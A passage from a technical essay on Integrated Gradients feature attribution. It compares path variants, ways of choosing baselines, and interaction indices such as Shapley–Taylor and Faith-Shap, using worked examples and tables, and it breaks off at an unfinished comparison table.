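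The straight-line path has a similar problem. Sundararajan and Najmi think it is milder for photographs, because a dimmed photograph looks more natural than one with parts blacked out. It is worse for blended word vectors. In one test of a language model, *Jacobian Scopes* found that partway along the path, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and", which had little to do with the prediction. The gradients were also very large near the zero baseline, so the least realistic part of the path dominated the total.

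A method that evaluates the model only on realistic inputs can't guarantee both completeness and the dummy axiom. In the earlier example of two binary features that always match, the functions $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ return the same output for every input that occurs, so such a method must give both functions the same scores. The dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for the unused feature in each function, so both features would have to score 0, and the scores couldn't sum to 1/2 as completeness requires.

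### Changing the path

Many variants of IG change the path or how credit accumulates along it. Some are meant to avoid unnatural inputs, and others to reduce noise or use knowledge about the data.

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduce **Blur IG** in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. They start from a photograph so blurred that it holds no information and gradually sharpen it. For each pixel, they multiply the slope of the model's output with respect to that pixel by its change in brightness at each step, then add up the products. They chose this path because an intermediate image should not contain anything absent from the original. Mixing a photograph with random noise can create new spots and edges, but blurring only removes them. They cite a proof that, among a broad class of filters, only the Gaussian blur has this property and treats all directions and scales alike.

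The method satisfies completeness, with the fully blurred image as the baseline. It doesn't preserve symmetry, because two equally bright pixels with the same role can change differently if their surroundings differ. Xu and colleagues argue that the symmetry axiom makes little sense for images because it doesn't account for where the pixels are. They also cite a theorem that would give affine scale invariance, but changing the units of one pixel changes the path, because blurring mixes neighbouring pixels. A dark pixel next to a bright spot can brighten and then darken along the path, so the results about monotone paths don't apply.

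Most of the evidence for Blur IG is example images. In one, a network identified a carton as eggnog, and only Blur IG, of three methods, highlighted the label. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which supports the explanation that it relied on the label. Blur IG also shows at what level of detail the features behind a prediction appear. The network could recognize a steel arch bridge while the image was still quite blurred, but a Maltese dog only when the image was nearly sharp.

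**Guided IG.** The straight line can pass through regions where the slopes are large for pixels that have nothing to do with the prediction. *Guided Integrated Gradients* tries to avoid these regions. At each step, it takes the pixels that haven't reached their final brightness and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes towards it.

For example, let $F = x_1 + x_1x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The slopes are $1 + x_2$ for $x_1$ and $x_1$ for $x_2$, so $x_2$ has the smaller slope at the start and moves first. Its slope stays at 0 as it moves because $x_1$ is still 0. Then $x_1$ moves with a slope of 2. This path gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 0, even though resetting $x_2$ to 0 would halve the output. IG gives them 1.5 and 0.5.

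The same example shows why Guided IG breaks linearity. It gives the two features scores of 1 and 0 for $x_1$ alone, and 1/2 each for $x_1x_2$, where the slopes are tied and the features move together. These scores add up to 1.5 and 0.5, but Guided IG gives 2 and 0 for the sum $x_1 + x_1x_2$. The path depends on the model, so a sum of two models can have a different path from either one.

The path can also stray far from the straight line, so the paper fixes some points on the line that the path must cross. Using more points brings the results closer to IG. The paper reports less noise in its maps and better results than related methods in nearly every image experiment. These tests favour concentrated maps, and a method that tends to give no credit to low-slope features would produce such maps.

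**Graph-based IG.** Some models classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For these models, *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the straight line from baseline to input with the shortest routes through the graph from a distant node to the node being explained. At each hop, the method multiplies the change in each feature by the model's gradient for that feature at the node where the hop starts, so every point it uses is a real node.

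The scores may not sum exactly to the change in output. Simpson and colleagues prove only "path-wise" completeness, in which the scores sum to the change in output counted once for each shortest route. Their proof treats the hops as a continuous integral and omits a factor in their formula that divides each route's contribution by its length. Large hops can also violate sensitivity (a) and symmetry, although they state that both hold. On the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, a single hop from 2 to 0 gives a score of 0 because the slope at 2 is 0, although the output falls from 1 to 0. For $x_1x_2$, a route through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives all the credit to $x_2$.

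The method was tested on four artificial and three real graphs by setting the features of the nodes that each method ranked as important to zero and measuring how far the prediction fell. On one artificial graph the average fall was 0.056, against 0.034 for the best version of IG. On another it was 0.023 against 0.021. On Cora, a standard citation dataset, one version of IG did better by 0.0012. These differences are small, and setting features to zero again creates unnatural inputs.

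**Path-sampled IG**, a method from Kamalov and colleagues, keeps the straight line but draws the baseline at random from the points on it and averages the IG scores. A gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only when the sampled baseline lies before it. Under uniform sampling this happens with probability $\alpha$, which gives the gradient the weight of $\alpha$ described earlier.

Cutting the variance to a third reduces the typical error only to about 58% of its former size. On a linear model, the scores fall to 50% of their former size, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the scores. One of the paper's three test functions is linear, but the published comparison reports only the variance.

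In biology, one gene may control another, and researchers often want to credit the controlling gene. *Causal Integrated Gradients* requires a graph of which features cause which, and a second model trained to predict each feature from its causes. As the features move along the line from baseline to input, the method credits the predictable part of each feature's movement to its causes and the rest to the feature itself.

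For example, let the model be $F = x_2$, and suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and always equals it. IG gives all the credit to $x_2$, while causal IG gives it all to $x_1$, which the model doesn't use. Causal IG deliberately breaks the dummy axiom, but it keeps completeness because it only reassigns credit. It evaluates the model at the same points as ordinary IG, so it doesn't avoid unrealistic inputs.

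On artificial data with known causal effects, its feature rankings matched those effects best, and its accuracy was similar to that of causal Shapley values with a small fraction of the computation. That test used the true causal mechanisms instead of learned ones. On simulated cells and on real cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, it ranked the controlling genes higher than IG did. The result on real cells is more useful for practice because only an approximate causal graph was available.

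| Variant | What changes | Axioms it keeps | Axioms it weakens or gives up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | Path goes from blurred to sharp | Completeness, dummy, linearity, implementation invariance | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Mostly example images |
| Guided IG | Features with small slopes move first | Completeness, sensitivity (a), dummy, implementation invariance | Linearity; symmetry holds only if tied features move together | Image tests, with better results in nearly all |
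| Graph-based IG | Path hops between real nodes | Dummy, linearity, implementation invariance | Completeness, sensitivity (a), symmetry | Seven graphs, with mostly small gains |
| Path-sampled IG | Later gradients count more | Dummy, linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance | Completeness, sensitivity (a) | Three small functions with artificial noise |
| Causal IG | Credit moves to a feature's causes | Completeness; linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance under conditions on the causal graph and the second model | Dummy | One artificial test and two on gene data |

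### Paths that stay close to the data

Other variants try to keep every intermediate input realistic. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists methods that use an image-generating model to choose the path, which makes the scores depend on a second network. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) avoids this dependence for genetic data by routing the path through the genotypes of people in the training set. It points out that rounding each gene variant to a possible value is not enough, because the resulting combination may still not occur in anyone.

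Attributions can depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs even when every point on the path is realistic. Suppose that two features range from 0 to 1 and are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere on that diagonal, but a path along it gives all the credit to the first feature for $x_1$ and to the second feature for $x_2$. This happens because a partial derivative measures the effect of moving one feature without the other, which takes the input off the diagonal.

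## Choosing the baseline

Every path needs a starting point. The axioms hold whatever baseline an analyst picks, so they give no help in picking one.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the model's score is near zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output. The baseline should also convey "a complete absence of signal", so that whatever the attributions show comes from the input. They explained that a near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until a network gives it a zero score for "elephant". Attributions measured against that image could contain traces of the alteration.

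"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image as the baseline for object recognition. Random noise contains no objects either, but the paper suggests that black might give cleaner edges. For text, it uses a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector.

### Four baselines that all score zero

The function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) shows how little the first condition settles. It returns 0 at all four of these baselines:

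| Baseline | Intermediate input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(\alpha, \alpha)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | $(\alpha, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $(1, \alpha)$ | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | $(2 - \alpha, \alpha)$ | −1/2 | 3/2 |

Each pair of scores sums to 1, as completeness requires. In the last row, $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1 while the product's slope with respect to $x_1$, which equals $x_2$, averages 1/2. The score for $x_1$ is therefore $-1 \times \tfrac12$. It is negative because the product is smaller when $x_1$ is 1 than when it is 2.

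More generally, the model's output at the baseline $(c, 0)$ is zero for every $c$, and $x_1$ receives an attribution of $(1 - c)/2$. An analyst who is free to choose $c$ can therefore give $x_1$ any attribution and still pass the near-zero check.

The second condition is supposed to rule out most of these baselines, but whether (0, 0) represents absence depends on what the numbers stand for. If they are the length and width of a carpet, 0 is a natural choice for both. If $x_1$ is an exchange rate and $x_2$ a sum of money, last month's rate would be a more sensible baseline for $x_1$ than 0, because an unknown rate is not a rate of 0. A black screen may not represent absence for an agent either, because it can be an observation that calls for a particular action.

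### Features that match the baseline

IG multiplies each average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always scores 0, however much the model depends on it. That score is reasonable if the shared value means that nothing is there, but misleading if the value is itself evidence.

Suppose a model recognizes black ink on white paper by computing $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of the paper and $x_2$ is the brightness of the ink. The input is (1, 0). The model returns 0 for both an all-black baseline, (0, 0), and an all-white baseline, (1, 1). With the black baseline, the paper gets an attribution of 1 and the ink gets 0. With the white baseline, the attributions are reversed.

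*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports the same effect in photographs. With a black baseline, IG did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour. The paper also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, IG attributes none of the predicted high risk to blood sugar, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

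*LIG* (2026) had to work around this inside a language model. To measure how each token affects the result at one position, it used the vector of the token at that position as the baseline for every token, so that token's own score was always 0. The paper replaced the 0 with the token's score from a zero baseline, rescaled to match the other scores. But the other tokens' scores already added up to the whole change in output, so any nonzero replacement breaks completeness.

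### What could stand for a missing word

No word has the all-zero vector, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that it isn't a valid input to a text model. They defended it as a baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of unimportance. This argument is weaker for many current language models, which rescale each vector to a standard size before the first layer processes it. Halving a word's vector then changes little at that stage, and much of the effect of shrinking it appears only when the vector is very close to zero. This may be one reason *Jacobian Scopes* found such large gradients near zero.

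Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four baselines on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. They built one each from zeros, the average word vector, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mask token that stands for a hidden word. All four left the markers for the start and end of the text unchanged, so those markers always scored 0. On about 4,700 short texts, they removed the words with the largest scores and measured how much the output changed, then repeated the test keeping only those words.

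The choice made little difference. The mask token did slightly but consistently worse than the other three, which were about equal. The researchers preferred zeros, partly because the model's output for that baseline was closest to zero at most text lengths. But an output near zero is not evidence that the scores are right, as the four baselines for $x_1x_2$ show.

The mask token did poorly even though the underlying model, RoBERTa, was trained to fill in masked words. That training hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so a text made up entirely of mask tokens was unfamiliar to the model. The case for masks is stronger in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which uses them as the baseline for a diffusion language model. Such a model learns to reconstruct texts with anything from a few to nearly all of their tokens masked, so it learns to treat the mask as "no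 information at this position". Its training covers the two ends of the path from mask to word but not the blends between them, although the paper claims that it covers the whole path.

Most language models are instead trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. According to the paper, baselines of zeros and of padding both lie outside these models' training data.

### Shifting every input by a constant

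Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether changing only the encoding of the data changes the attributions. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. To cancel this shift, they replaced the constant term $b$ of each first-layer unit with $b - w \cdot m$, where $w$ is the unit's weights and $m$ is the shift. Both networks therefore had the same weights, and they gave the same outputs and gradients for every image.

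IG with a baseline of zeros still gave the two networks different maps. A baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the data gave identical maps, because that value shifted with the images.

This happens for the same reason as with the two encodings of $x_1x_2$ earlier. In the second encoding 0 stands for white, so one map compares each pixel with black and the other with white.

Kindermans and colleagues then made the lowest-value baseline fail too, by adding a different constant to each pixel. When the constants formed a checkerboard, the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. They also constructed a shift from a drawing of a cat, small enough that the digit remained visible, and the attributions for the digit showed the cat.

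"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" proposes that attributions should not change under such shifts. IG meets this requirement if the analyst shifts the baseline by the same $m$ as the data. In the cat experiment, neither baseline was shifted by $m$, so each contained the cat pattern in the original encoding. The experiment shows that "zero" and "lowest value" do not adequately describe a baseline, and that someone who controls the preprocessing can produce a misleading map without changing any predictions. It does not show that IG misread the network.

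Preprocessing also affects what a zero baseline means. Many programs subtract the average of each feature before the data reach the model, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that zero then stands for the average state. Two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may therefore have used different images, one black and one grey. A method can also fix the baseline without the analyst knowing it. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for example, always uses zero as the reference.

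### Tests of image baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception-v4, an image classifier, had labelled correctly. They replaced the pixels with the highest attributions with either average values or blurred versions, and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. Baselines drawn from training photographs or from uniform random noise did better than most others. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random attributions. Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude which baseline is best.

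*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh et al., 2020) compared a baseline of zeros with one of uniform noise on 1,000 photographs and two networks. Its main measure summarizes how much of the network's score remains as noise replaces the top-ranked regions, so lower is better. Switching from the zero baseline to the noise baseline lowered this measure from 23.6 to 21.5 on one network and from 22.9 to 21.1 on the other. Averaging over five noise baselines instead of one made the maps smoother but hardly changed these figures.

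These tests must replace the deleted pixels with something, and that replacement is itself a baseline. Goh and colleagues filled the regions with uniform noise, which was also used for the baseline that did better, so the test may have favored that baseline. The good result for blurring in the other study has the same weakness.

More recent figures show that the baseline can matter as much as the attribution method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tested three path methods on 500 photographs, with a score based on inserting and deleting pixels (higher is better):

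| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

IG is far behind Guided IG with a baseline of zeros, but ahead of it with a blurred copy of the image. A researcher who tested only zeros, the usual default, would have concluded that IG was much worse than the other methods. Guided IG beats the paper's own method if both start from the average colour. Spectral IG's results vary least across baselines, which is an advantage for someone who has no reason to prefer one baseline.

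### Proposed replacements

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to black images and zeros. Each compares the input with something different, so the scores answer a different question.

| Baseline | Question the scores answer | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random training examples | Why does this output differ from the average output? | Many more samples; opposite contrasts can cancel |
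| Blurred copy | What does the fine detail add? | Little credit for even areas; someone must set the blur |
| Most distant image | Why this picture and not something like its negative? | The baseline still shows the picture's outlines |
| Nearest undecided input | What separates this input from a toss-up? | A search for each input; can hide opposing evidence |
| Plausible edited image | Which of the edits changed the decision? | Needs an image-generating model |
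| Examples of another class | What distinguishes this input from that class? | Needs labelled examples; depends on which ones |
| Trained mask token | What do the words add to a fully masked text? | Works only if training included such texts |

**Expected gradients** uses random training examples. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced it as a way to eliminate the choice of a baseline. It averages IG over a distribution $D$ of baselines:

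$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, a program repeatedly draws one example $x'$ and one position $\alpha$ on the line and computes the gradient at that point, then averages the results. The scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$.

Averaging scores over several baselines helps when a feature matches one of them. In the ink example, an equal mix of black and white baselines gives the ink and the paper 1/2 each. But scores with opposite signs can cancel. For the model $F(x) = 2x$ with an input of 5, baselines of 0 and 10 give scores of 10 and −10, which average to 0. In any linear model, a feature whose value equals its average over the baselines gets no credit, as with marginal Shapley values.

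The analyst also has to choose $D$. A hospital could compare a patient with all its patients or only with healthy ones, and the scores would mean different things. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether the method has only postponed the problem, and it seems to have. They also found that with 500 samples the scores were further from the required total than IG's were. Kamalov and colleagues offered path-sampled IG as a solution that needs less computation, but all its baselines lie on the line from a starting point that the analyst still has to choose.

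**Blurred and distant baselines** depend on the image. Blurring barely changes a clear sky, so the sky gets little credit even if the network uses it. The most distant baseline makes each pixel black if it is brighter than mid-grey and white if it is darker. Every pixel therefore differs from its baseline value, but Sturmfels and colleagues note that this baseline reveals so much about the original image that it hardly represents missing information.

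In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose using the **nearest undecided input** as the baseline. They argue that a neutral baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model gives two classes equal probability, and that it should resemble the training data and be as close as possible to the input. Their algorithm steps towards random examples of whichever class is currently less probable until the probabilities are equal. They tested it only on artificial data, where it found the boundary reliably.

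They regard it as an advantage that all the scores are then positive. But this can hide a feature that counted against the decision. Suppose a linear model outputs $x_1 + x_2$, the class boundary is where this equals 0, and the input is (3, −1). The nearest boundary point is (2, −2), so IG gives each feature a score of 1. A baseline of (0, 0), which is also on the boundary, gives scores of 3 and −1, so the second feature's negative contribution is visible. For any linear model, the nearest boundary point splits the total in proportion to the squared coefficients. The percentages are therefore the same for every input and can't explain what was special about one case.

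**Counterfactual baselines** are realistic images that the classifier labels differently from the input. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) used an image generator to edit faces and chest X-rays until the classifier changed its decision. They then moved from the edited image back to the original through the generator's internal representation, so that the intermediate images also looked plausible. The attributions help to separate the edits that affected the classifier from incidental ones. The generator should produce visible, meaningful changes rather than imperceptible ones, but the explanation then depends on which changes it can make.

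**Contrastive baselines** come from real examples of another class. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect tumours in microscope slides divided into small patches. They found the usual baselines unsatisfactory because zeros could have an unintended meaning in the model's representation of a patch, the average patch favoured the most common class, and random patches could come from the same class as the slide. For a slide with a tumour, they instead drew the baseline from tumour-free slides.

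They also attribute the squared distance between the model's raw scores for the input and for the baseline, instead of a class score. If a model has one raw score, the total to divide is 4 whether that score moves from 0 to 2 or from 0 to −2, so the total no longer shows which class the evidence favours. The paper reports better results on slides from three cancer datasets. Its new tests start from patches of the opposite class, the same material as the baseline, and add the slide's own patches in order of score. Ordinary IG can use the same baseline without the squared distance, which keeps the sign.

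### Free parameter or question?

Goh and colleagues suggest that IG's need for a baseline may be "a fundamental flaw in its design". A single baseline would have to suit every input and also stay close to the data, and there may be no such baseline. Black images and noise are both unlike anything in a typical classifier's training data. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations.

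The opposing view is that the baseline states the question. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network to estimate the Earth's average temperature, without natural year-to-year fluctuations, from simulated temperature maps. For the map of 2022 it returned 15.4°C. They explained this one prediction with four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of scores | Regions with the largest scores |
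|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4 | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The first row explains why the planet isn't at freezing point, and the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. A climate scientist could want either answer, though the second is more likely to be useful. An approximate Shapley method gave almost the same maps as IG when both used the same baseline, probably because the network was small and nearly linear.

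In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) compare the baseline to the road used to measure a car's speed. They recommend a black image because, they argue, people and models both judge images by pixel values implicitly measured from 0. The constant-shift test undermines that argument, since 0 can just as easily represent white. Cui and Fan also observe that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, so its output at the baseline isn't zero.

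The second view is better. Contributions depend on the baseline even in a linear model, as in the investment example, where all the methods agree and so none can be blamed for the dependence. The objection that no baseline suits every input is also much weaker if different questions call for different baselines.

But this defence only works for users who have a comparison in mind. Few people looking at a photograph of a whale wonder why the network classified it as a whale rather than as a black image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that in weather forecasting it is unclear what an empty state would be, and that an average of many states may never occur. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that classifiers need only one uninformative baseline because the classes already define the contrast. The ink example is a counterexample, because black and white are equally neutral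 baselines there but give opposite answers. Having a clear comparison in mind also doesn't make the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input meaningful.

### What to disclose

On either view, readers can't interpret a set of scores without knowing the baseline. A report should give the baseline's values after preprocessing, or show it as an image, since "zero" and "black" are ambiguous. It should also give the model's output at the baseline and at the input. If the baselines were drawn at random, the report should name the dataset they came from and give the number drawn. It should separately label features that match the baseline, because they score 0 even if the model uses them.

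Comparisons between attribution methods should use the same baseline for all of them, as Mamalakis and colleagues advise. Otherwise, differences caused by the baselines can look like differences between the methods.

An analyst who treats the baseline as defining the question should write that question out, for example "why 15.4°C and not 14.1°C?", and choose it before looking at the maps. Trying ten baselines and publishing the neatest result means choosing the question based on its answer. An analyst with no definite comparison in mind should report the scores for several reasonable baselines. If a feature's score changes sign between them, as $x_1$'s does in the function $x_1x_2$, the analyst should not describe that feature as simply supporting or opposing the output.

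## Inputs that matter only in combination

Even with a sensible baseline, attribution scores can fail to show how a model combines its inputs. Features interact when the model's output can't be written as a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, as with the product $x_1x_2$ from earlier sections. In the next example, the scores do not reflect the interaction at all.

### Two switches and one light

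Take a staircase light with one switch upstairs and another downstairs. Write 0 for a switch that is down and 1 for one that is up. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call exclusive-or:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so the light is off in both. On the straight path both switches equal $\alpha$, and the slope in each is $1 - 2\alpha$. This falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages 0, so IG gives each switch a score of 0. For the Shapley value, whichever switch moves first turns the light on and gets 1, and the other turns it off and gets −1. Averaged over both orders, each switch also gets 0.

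The scores are the same as for a light that isn't connected to anything, yet flipping either switch at (1, 1) would turn the light on.

The scores of 0 and 0 violate no axiom. Sensitivity (a) doesn't apply, because the input differs from the baseline in two features, and the dummy axiom constrains only unused features. Completeness requires the scores to sum to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 0$, and symmetry preservation requires them to be equal, so any method that satisfies both must give 0 and 0.

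A different baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline sets both switches to 1/2, the output there is 1/2, and IG and the Shapley value both give each switch −1/4 for the input (1, 1). They give the same scores for (0, 0), so the scores don't distinguish both switches up from both switches down.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, describe the general difficulty by treating the scores as predictions. Suppose that adding a feature's score to the baseline output should give the output after that feature switches to its input value. For the light, the scores $a_1$ and $a_2$ would have to satisfy

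$$a_1 = 1, \qquad a_2 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 = 0,$$

which is impossible. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ such equations, counting the baseline itself, and only $n$ scores.

The Shapley values minimize a weighted sum of squared errors over all these equations, subject to an exact match at the baseline and at the full input. For the light, the exact match requires $a_2 = -a_1$, so the error $(1 - a_1)^2 + (1 - a_2)^2$ is smallest when both scores are 0. These scores predict that the light is off when only one switch is up, but it is on in both of those cases.

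### How the two methods split a product

IG's treatment of interactions follows from its rule of splitting products of powers, also called monomials, in proportion to the exponents. To derive the rule, take $F = x_1^a x_2^b$ with a baseline of zeros. At the point $(\alpha x_1, \alpha x_2)$, the slope in $x_1$ is $a\,\alpha^{a+b-1} x_1^{a-1} x_2^b$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = x_1 \int_0^1 a\,\alpha^{a+b-1}\,x_1^{a-1}x_2^b\,d\alpha = \frac{a}{a+b}\,x_1^a x_2^b$$

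The same calculation works for any number of features. For $x_1^2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The Shapley value gives each feature in the product an equal share, here 1/3, whatever the exponents are. The two rules agree on the staircase light because both exponents in $x_1x_2$ are 1. Each switch gets 1 from its own term and half of −2 from the product, for a total of 0.

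*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) treats splitting credit equally between the features as unsophisticated for a product such as $x_1^{100}x_2$. I think this is only partly right, because setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output. The same disagreement arises over the smaller of two numbers.

### A gate and a signal

Neither IG nor the Shapley value shows what role each feature plays. Suppose a heater has an on/off switch $g$ (0 or 1) and a dial $s$, and its heat output is $g \times s$. With the switch on and the dial at 6, the output is 6. From a baseline of (0, 0), both methods attribute 3 to the switch and 3 to the dial.

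The width and length of a rectangle 1 metre wide and 6 metres long would get the same scores for their contributions to its area. But the switch is a gate, which determines whether the dial has any effect. Turning the dial up by 1 adds 1 unit of heat if the heater is on and nothing if it is off. The dial's score of 3 doesn't show that its effect depends on the switch.

Changing the split doesn't help. If a program computed $g^3s$ instead, IG would give 4.5 to the switch and 1.5 to the dial, and a reader still couldn't tell from those numbers that the switch controls the dial.

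With the switch off and the dial at 6, both scores are 0 from the same baseline, although the switch keeps the heater cold. A baseline with the switch on and the dial at 0 is more informative, because IG then gives the switch −3 and the dial 3, which at least shows that the switch works against the dial. An agent that opens a door only when it holds a key has the same structure, with the key in the role of the switch.

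### Giving pairs and groups their own scores

The obvious remedy is to score joint effects separately. For two features, start from the output with both at their input values, subtract the outputs with only one of them there, and add back the output at the baseline:

$$F(x_{\{1,2\}}) - F(x_{\{1\}}) - F(x_{\{2\}}) + F(x')$$

Here $x_S$ is the input with the features outside $S$ reset to the baseline. If the features act separately, the result is 0. For the staircase light it is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$, and for the heater it is 6.

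**The synergy function** extends this calculation to groups of any size. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define the synergy of a group $S$ as

$$\phi_S(F)(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, F(x_T)$$

For the light, each switch alone has a synergy of 1 and the pair has a synergy of −2, matching the terms of the formula $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. In general, the synergies of all groups, including the constant for the empty group, add up to the output. A group's synergy is 0 whenever any of its features is at its baseline value.

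Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that this is the only method of scoring every group of features that meets four conditions. The scores must satisfy completeness. A group must score 0 if it contains a feature the function doesn't use. It must also score 0 if its features have no effect while all the others stay at the baseline. If a group scores 0 for one function, adding that function to another must not change the group's score for the other.

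The decomposition into single and joint effects depends on the baseline. From a baseline of (1/2, 1/2), neither switch has an effect alone, but the pair has a synergy of −1/2. From another baseline, the same wiring can have both single and joint effects.

**Integrated Hessians**, the method introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, applies IG twice. A feature's IG score is itself a function of the input, so IG can divide that score among the features. For $i \neq j$, the result is

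$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how the slope in one feature changes as the other moves. For the light it is −2 everywhere, and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = -1/2$. Each switch also keeps a main effect of 1/2, so the four numbers sum to 0. The negative pair score distinguishes having both switches up from having both down, where every score is 0.

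The main effects are harder to interpret because either switch alone changes the output by 1. Integrated Hessians assigns part of every joint effect to the single features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this a flaw and propose an augmented version that assigns the synergies of single features and pairs directly and uses Integrated Hessians only for the rest.

Another problem is that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist. *Explaining Explanations* therefore replaces each ReLU with softplus before computing the interactions, without retraining the network.

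**The Shapley–Taylor index** requires a maximum group size. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define it for pairs as follows:

1. Give each single feature the change in output when it alone moves from the baseline to its input value.
2. Put all the features in a random order.
3. For each pair, compute the joint effect with the features that come before both of them already at their input values, and the rest at the baseline.
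4. Average each pair's joint effect over all orders.

With only two features, no other feature can come before both, so the light's scores are again 1, 1 and −2. The parliament from the section on Shapley values, where any two of the three parties form a majority, is a better illustration. The Shapley value gives each party 1/3. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each party 0, because no party can form a majority alone, and gives each pair 1/3. An older method, the Shapley interaction index, gives each pair 0 and all three parties together −2, a result that Dhamdhere and colleagues reasonably call non-intuitive.

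**Faith-Shap** extends the least-squares view of the Shapley value. It scores every group of up to $\ell$ features so that, for every set of features, the scores of the groups inside it add up as closely as possible to the model's output for that set. The sum must equal the output exactly at the baseline and at the full input. With $\ell = 1$ the result is the Shapley value. With $\ell = 2$ there are enough scores to fit the light example exactly, with 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair.

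Tsai and colleagues use an example of 11 people working on a task to show how this can differ from the Shapley–Taylor index. A person working alone produces nothing. In a larger group, each person adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation, so all 11 together produce $11 - 55 \times 0.1 = 5.5$.

| Method | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

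The Shapley–Taylor index credits each person only with what they would produce alone, which is nothing here. It therefore divides the entire 5.5 among the pairs, giving them positive scores even though pairing people lowers output. If each pair loses 0.2 instead, the total is 0 and so is every Shapley–Taylor score. Faith-Shap describes the group much better here, but its score of 0.95 is not what anyone would produce alone.

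Here are the scores for the two earlier examples side by side:

| Method | Light: each switch | Light: pair | Heater: switch and dial | Heater: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
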